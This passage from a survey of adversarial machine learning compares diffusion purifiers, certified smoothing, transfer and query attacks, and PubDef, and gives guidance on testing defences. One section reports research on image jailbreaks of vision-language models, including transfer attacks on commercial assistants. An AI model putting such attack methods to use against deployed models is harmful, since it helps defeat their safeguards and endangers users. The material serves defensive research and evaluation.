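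In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured both possibilities and found mistakes in earlier code for computing gradients. In one, rounding made the attacker's calculation call the network at slightly different diffusion times from the defence. They ran AutoAttack with corrected gradients for up to 100 steps. The table gives their results for 256 pictures from each dataset, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They purified each picture ten times for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet.

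| Dataset, classifier and purifier | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, every run must be right | Attacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure | 91.0% | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, GDMP | 92.2% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, DiffPure | 77.0% | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, DiffPure | 77.3% | 21.1% | 32.8% |

The relevant score depends on the system. A login service can block someone after a few failed attempts, but a spammer can send the same picture as often as they like. The majority vote protects better in either case, though it multiplies the computation needed for cleaning. On CIFAR-10, testing the vote with BPDA would have greatly overstated its protection, giving DiffPure a score of 72.3% instead of 39.5%.

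Kassis and colleagues also tested whether the extra loss in *DiffAttack* helped once the gradients were correct. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, the loss weakened the attack, leaving majority-vote accuracy at 42.2% instead of 32.8%. The original improvement therefore probably came from better gradients.

MimicDiffusion shows that a defence can appear secure when the attack leaves out part of the gradient. It generates a picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. To calculate how the input affects the output, the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues included those derivatives, a majority vote over 128 purifications classified only 26% to 28% of the attacked pictures correctly.

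#### Attacks without a norm limit

An ℓ∞ attack can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and the noise masks such fine patterns fairly well. Kassis and colleagues therefore built a low-frequency attack, which changes neighbouring pixels together. It learns a separate smoothing filter for every pixel and limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of image difference based on a neural network's features. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help much either, with accuracy at 0.8%.

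These scores aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results, because the attacker has a different budget. But they weaken the claim that diffusion purifiers handle unfamiliar attacks well, which was one of the main reasons to prefer them to adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) likewise reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack. It also proposes a new purifier and reports that it remains substantially more robust, but the first results reported for DiffPure were also strong, before other researchers examined it.

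#### Purification against adversarial training

With the usual ℓ∞ budgets, adversarial training now does better than purification on most of these tests. Lee and Kim measured 69.0% accuracy under PGD for Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 39.5% for a classifier of the same architecture behind DiffPure with a majority vote. Gowal and colleagues had trained theirs on images from a diffusion model, so this kind of generator helped more as a source of training data than as a filter. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scored 39.3% under AutoAttack in Nie and colleagues' tests, compared with 29.7% for the same network behind DiffPure with a vote.

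Lee and Kim's own purifier is a partial exception. It cleans each picture eight times, with less noise in the early rounds, and takes a vote over ten runs. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 42.2% under PGD, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 they tested. On CIFAR-10 it scored 55.8%, about ten points behind adversarial training. These tests predate the corrections in *DiffBreak*, so the results may be too favourable.

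Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier can also make it less robust. Nie and colleagues had found that it made such a classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim used better gradients in their attack and found that it lowered the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' classifier from 69.0% to 58.2%.

### Which parts of DiffPure a substitute needs

Researchers have attacked DiffPure through its classifier alone, its diffusion model alone and both together. The table lists CIFAR-10 results for a budget of 8/255, the same classifier design and t* = 0.1. Without an attack, DiffPure scored 89.0%.

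| What the attacker used to compute gradients | Attack | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | AutoAttack | 89.6% |
| Diffusion model only | APGD | 85.0% |
| Both, with adjoint gradients | APGD | 75.9% |
| Both, with a shortened reverse process | PGD | 46.8% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The last figure comes from Lee and Kim, and the others come from Nie and colleagues.

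Adversarial examples crafted against the undefended classifier reduced its accuracy to zero but had no measurable effect on DiffPure. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was 67.0% on examples transferred from an undefended ResNet-50, compared with 67.8% on clean images. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) still relies on this kind of test. It runs AutoAttack on an undefended ResNet-50, purifies the results, and concludes that diffusion models neutralise perturbations across different kinds of attack. The experiment supports that conclusion only for attackers who leave the purifier out of their substitute model.

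The substitute doesn't have to copy the purifier exactly. Diffusion models can use different samplers, which are procedures for running the reverse process. Lee and Kim built attacks with one of two samplers, DDPM or DDIM, and transferred them to a defence that used the other. With 100 noise steps, a defence with DDPM scored 44.8% when the attacker used the same sampler and 46.7% when the attacker used DDIM. A defence with DDIM scored 37.2% when the attacker used the same sampler and 40.5% when the attacker used DDPM. Using the wrong sampler in the substitute raised the defence's score by only two or three points, whereas leaving out the diffusion model had raised it by more than 40.

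In these tests, however, the attacker had the target's own classifier and diffusion model. In *TARO*'s additional transfer test, the attacker builds examples against an older purifier that uses the same diffusion model as the new one. The new purifier stayed robust, so sharing a diffusion model doesn't guarantee transfer when the cleaning procedure is very different. None of these experiments gave the attacker a separately trained diffusion model. Carlini and Wagner's success with their own copies of MagNet suggests that attacking with such a model might work, but we can't infer the success rate from their results. An attacker may not need to train one, because Nie and colleagues built DiffPure from diffusion models that anyone could download.

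Simpler cleaning methods also protect less when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read shopping pages. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attack took it into account. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The adaptive test covered only 60 pages, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drops are large.

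Attacks that use queries instead of gradients also failed to reveal the problem. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. DiffPure still had 85.4% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10, which Nie and colleagues took as direct evidence that gradient masking wasn't inflating their results. But a weak query attack can miss the same adversarial examples as an attack that uses bad gradients.

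### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the picture and uses the model to estimate that noise once for each possible label. It then picks the label with the lowest average error, because the model is best at denoising pictures that fit the label it was given. Like deep Bayes, this method estimates how probable the picture is given each class. Each estimate takes one pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through a long reverse process.

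*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes diffusion models as robust generative classifiers. Kassis and colleagues cite two such designs from 2024, one with a mathematical guarantee, but in their main experiments they attack purifiers. DiffPure's falling scores therefore don't measure how robust diffusion classifiers are, although they are a good reason to have those classifiers tested by people who didn't design them.

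### A guarantee from many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no later attack can invalidate. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses a ready-made diffusion model to denoise each copy before classification.

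The defender first chooses the standard deviation of the noise, σ. Diffusion models expect a particular amount of noise at each time, so the defender then picks the time at which

σ² = (1 − α) / α,

as *Beyond Classification* (2025) explains. One denoising step per copy is enough. At the speed that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure's full reverse process, 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, 1,000 votes would take almost three hours.

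Let p be a lower bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive the winning label. An attacker who changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes have to stay the same. In the worst case, the winner's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The winner keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than

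R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.32. If the attacker changes the picture by 0.2, the winning label still gets at least 68% of the votes.

The proof holds however the attacker found the perturbation, whether with a substitute model, exact gradients or a method not yet invented. It also holds when the diffusion model is poor, although the votes are then less consistent, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. The proof guarantees only that the attacker can't change a certified label, which may still be wrong.

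The main weakness is the small radius. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by about 1.5/255. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can make a change of length 1.74, more than five times the radius. Raising σ increases the radius for a given p but destroys more of the picture, so the votes become less consistent.

The certified radius also grows only slowly with more votes. If all the votes agree and the defender wants 99.9% confidence in the bound, then with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.62 for 1,000 votes and 0.95 for 100,000.

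Within these limits, the diffusion model was a clear improvement. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* reports better certified results than any earlier defence for ℓ2 changes of up to 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second round of smoothing around each purified image and reports better results than eight other methods.

Kassis and colleagues did not attack certified defences, arguing that thousands of samples per picture take too much computation and that people may not notice changes well outside the certified radius. Their low-frequency attack has no ℓ2 limit, so it could succeed against a certified system without contradicting the proof.

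## Can a defender count on attackers lacking a close substitute?

MagNet failed when Carlini and Wagner attacked it using their own copies of it, and DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 roughly halved once the attack included the diffusion model. Such defences could still be useful if real attackers could not build such close substitutes. A defender who relies on this is assuming limits on what attackers can download, what they can train and how often they can query the system.

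### What brings a substitute closer

Attackers can often start from the same materials as the defender. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much sharing each of these materials helps. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face pictures, covering every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. Pretraining is a network's first round of training on a large general dataset, and developers often download the resulting weights instead of repeating it. They then attacked each detector with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested the altered pictures on the other 59.

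To isolate each ingredient's effect, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the others. Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact network design helped the attacker most, raising the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under a version of Carlini–Wagner that averages over small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the same pretraining added 21 points and sharing the same training data added 19. So an attacker who can't guess the target's architecture may still be able to build a close substitute by starting from the same public weights or data.

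Attackers can also use published defence code. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the attacker builds adversarial examples through one public diffusion purifier and sends them to systems with other purifiers, including DiffPure, JPEG compression and blurring. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and no queries to the target systems, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier, which the attacker also had, so an attacker without it would probably succeed less often. But the result suggests that keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between purifiers at random, offers little protection.

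An attacker can also train a substitute on the target's answers. In their data-strength study, Mahmood and colleagues found that these substitutes improve as the attacker gets more training pictures. In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues removed the need for real pictures by having the attacker use a generative model. The model generates pictures, the target labels them, and the substitute learns to give the same answers. The generator's training favours pictures on which the substitute and the target still disagree, and a second objective makes it cover every class.

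The table gives success rates for BIM, a multi-step version of FGSM. The comparison substitute was trained on the real training images, while the DaST substitutes were trained on the target's outputs, either its probabilities or only its labels.

| Target | Trained on real pictures | DaST, probabilities | DaST, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 network (VGG-16) | 59.2% | 59.7% | 28.4% |
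| Example MNIST model on Microsoft Azure | 66.3% | 96.4% | 98.4% |

The CIFAR-10 substitute trained on probabilities classified only 25% of the test pictures correctly, yet its attacks transferred as well as those from a network trained on the real data. The choice of network made a large difference to BIM, whose success rate rose to 93.1% with VGG-13, a close relative of the target, but was 31.7% with ResNet-18. But VGG-13 was the worst of the three substitutes under FGSM, at 6.9%, so a related architecture didn't guarantee a better attack.

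The Azure result is less alarming than it sounds. The target was a tutorial model with 91.9% accuracy, which is poor for MNIST, and the label-only substitute took 20 million queries to train. Zhou and colleagues argue that these queries are hard to trace because each one is a different picture, but a service that limits queries per customer would notice the volume. Defense-GAN would need more than five months to answer that many queries on one graphics card. None of DaST's targets had a generative defence, so it is unclear how well DaST would copy one.

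### Attacks that need no substitute

An attacker who can send queries may not need a substitute at all. If the target returns scores, the attacker can compare its answers to two nearly identical pictures. For a small step μ in a direction u,

slope of the score along u ≈ [ f(x + μu) − f(x) ] / μ.

With enough of these measurements, an attacker can estimate the gradient. The estimate covers the whole system, including any cleaning step, because every measurement comes from the target itself. Other attacks use only the predicted label and search for the point where it changes. Neither kind of attack depends on how closely a substitute model resembles the target.

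*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collected the published results of 20 black-box attacks. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the Square attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 every time, using an average of 73 queries. RayS, which uses only the target's predicted labels, succeeded 99.8% of the time with an average of 574 queries. On CIFAR-10, RayS also reached 99.8%, with 793 queries and a budget of about 8/255. The transfer attack from the data-strength study reached 74.1% on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker had all the target's training images.

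Mahmood and Rathbun conclude that the best query attacks succeed more often than the transfer attacks, but they ran no new tests comparing the two directly. They also warn against comparing success rates from papers with different rules. For example, the ZO-ADMM attack has a higher success rate than the ℓ2 version of the Square attack on the same network design, but ZO-ADMM's rate counts every misclassified picture, however much the attack changed it.

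Some attacks combine a substitute model with queries to the target. TREMBA first learns on another network which changes tend to work, then uses queries to adjust them. It needed an average of only 27 queries per picture, so a limit on queries protects less when a useful public model exists.

Query attacks need few queries when the attacker has only a few pictures, whereas a substitute takes many queries to train but can be reused. The DaST paper compares its method with the Boundary attack, which succeeded every time against the Azure model with an average of 671 queries per picture. The label-only substitute took 20 million queries, with which the Boundary attack could have handled about 30,000 pictures.

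These success rates mostly come from ordinary classifiers. With a randomized purifier, the output varies slightly between queries on the same picture, so the difference f(x + μu) − f(x) is partly noise. This may help explain why DiffPure did so well against the Square attack. The attacker can repeat each query and average the outputs, so the randomness increases the number of queries needed but does not remove the adversarial examples.

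### The case for relying on limited access

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *PubDef* that designing for a white-box attacker is too demanding. Adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on clean pictures, and few real attackers have the target's weights. The owner of an online service can keep the weights secret, return only labels, limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns. Those measures don't stop a transfer attack from a model that anyone can download. PubDef is designed to resist an attacker who can use every public model for the task but can't train a new one or run a query attack.

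Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a public source model and an attack algorithm, and the defender chooses a classifier. In a small version, the attacker uses PGD with one of four source models, and the defender picks one of four classifiers, each trained against one of those sources. Each classifier does well against attacks from its own source and worse against attacks from the others. If both sides randomize their choices optimally, the defender's expected accuracy is 73.0%.

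The defender can do better by training a single classifier against a mixture of attacks:

min over θ of: E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σ πᵢ · L(θ, xᵢ, y) ],

where xᵢ is the version of x made by the attacker's i-th strategy and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker uses it. With equal probabilities, accuracy against the four attacks was between 90.4% and 96.3%. This isn't necessarily the best possible classifier, because no efficient method is known for solving the larger game. It is cheaper than ordinary adversarial training, though. The attacks don't depend on θ, so the defender can prepare them in advance.

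Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small representative set. They found that how a source model was trained mattered most, and sorted the models into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and training to withstand corrupted images. They took one model from each group, preferring the most robust, and replaced it if another in its group produced stronger attacks on the finished classifier. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used three groups, because public ℓ2-trained models were hard to find.

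On CIFAR-10, the choice of source models affected accuracy under attack much more than their number did. Leaving out the ℓ2-trained source lowered accuracy by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained one lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about a point.

PubDef's main test used 11 attack algorithms on each of 24 public models, and the reported score is the lowest accuracy among the 264 results. Without a defence, accuracy under the worst attack was zero on all three datasets. The table compares PubDef with the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture.

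| Dataset | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef does well against the kind of attacker it assumes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its clean accuracy was at most two percentage points below that of an undefended network. It also resisted attacks that used source models and algorithms it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy under the worst of all 264 attacks was lower than under the attacks used in training by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points on ImageNet.

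PubDef fails against attackers with more access. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, and 1,000 queries with the Square attack reduce it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise, an existing defence against query attacks, raised that figure to 79.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 88.9%. This left PubDef without most of its advantage over adversarial training, which with the same noise scored 78.9% under attack and 85.0% on clean images.

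Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-funded attacker could train a private substitute and perhaps bypass PubDef. None of the 24 source models was trained the way PubDef was. In Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 tests, attacks worked best when the substitute was trained in the same way as the target, so a model trained like PubDef would be the obvious next source to try. PubDef also doesn't suit software that runs on customers' devices, because an attacker can extract the weights.

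Relying on attackers to lack a close substitute is most reasonable for a hosted service that gives each user few attempts and can act on a failed one. It is a poor choice for a defence with public code and an open interface.

### Transfer between vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, at first seemed to give defenders better reason to count on attackers lacking a close substitute. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models with pictures optimised to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Each picture worked on the model it was optimised against but hardly ever on another, even if the two shared a vision network or a language model. Optimising one picture against eight models at once didn't help it work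 on other models either.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When models shared the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data, an attack on one raised the others' score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Using eight such models as substitutes made the attack on the target almost as strong as a direct one. However, an additional stage of training prevented transfer even with all eight. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable attacks are impossible.

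Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation based on their distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations. In many of these models, a small network called an adapter translates picture features into a form the language model can use. Different models' adapters translate the same picture differently, so an optimised picture behaves like an attack on one model's internal representation. When the researchers skipped the adapter and attacked the translated features directly, the attacks did transfer. Text attacks on the same family of models also transferred, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. The researchers didn't test models without an adapter, so the explanation may not apply to them.

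Later work weakens the idea that these models are generally safe from transfer. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single public copy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and reports success rates of up to 84% on commercial services including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used another public model, ALBEF, to build its attacks and reports 67.7% success on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o.

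Attack success rates vary widely between targets. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims more than 90% success against three OpenAI models in its title, but one of its comparisons lists 85% for GPT-4o, 76% for Gemini 2.0 and 17% for Claude 3.5.

Differences in the attackers' goals probably explain most of this apparent conflict. The ALBEF attack, for instance, succeeds if the model's caption no longer fits the picture well enough, which is much easier than making one picture override a model's refusals for many requests. But the harder goal may become achievable, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer and attributes the earlier failures to pictures that fitted their substitute too closely. A defender therefore can't safely assume that a failed transfer attack reflects a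 lasting property of the target.

### What a sound test reports

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard framework for evaluating transfer attacks, a gap that may bias the results. Carlini and colleagues give general guidelines for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommending attacks adapted to the defence, a transfer attack from a similar substitute, and at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

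Testing a generative defence with one substitute isn't enough. A useful series of tests would start with an undefended substitute of a different design, move to one with the target's design and training data, and then add a separately trained copy of the cleaning step. The last test would be an adaptive white-box attack on the target itself. If the attack and budget stay the same throughout, the drop in accuracy from one substitute to the next shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker's ignorance. Higher accuracy in the white-box test than in a transfer test would suggest gradient masking, as it did with Defense-GAN.

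How well a substitute appears to work also depends on how the attack is scored. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* recommends a budget of 4/255 for attacks that aim for any error, because the usual 16/255 can distort an image enough to confuse models that share no weakness. It counts only images that every system classified correctly before the attack. To compare targets of different strength, it divides the transfer attack's success rate by the white-box attack's. A ratio near 1 means that the substitute worked almost as well as direct access to the target.

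The same report should include query attacks and state the number of queries and the size of the perturbation next to each success rate. A randomised defence also needs to be tested over repeated runs, as DiffPure was.

The average success rate across substitutes can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who tries several. Suppose three substitutes each fool the target on a different third of the pictures. The average success rate is 33%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on every picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend trying every attack on each input and counting the defence as successful on that input only if it withstands them all.

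In tests by Mamede and colleagues, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner variant 19.5%, averaged over substitutes. When they took the most effective combination of substitute and attack for each picture, the success rate was 64.5%. That figure excludes every substitute that shared the target's network design or had all of the target's manipulated training pictures. An attacker with only one attempt couldn't know which combination to use, so 64.5% is an upper estimate for such an attacker. One who can keep submitting versions of the same picture could come much closer to it, even without a close substitute.
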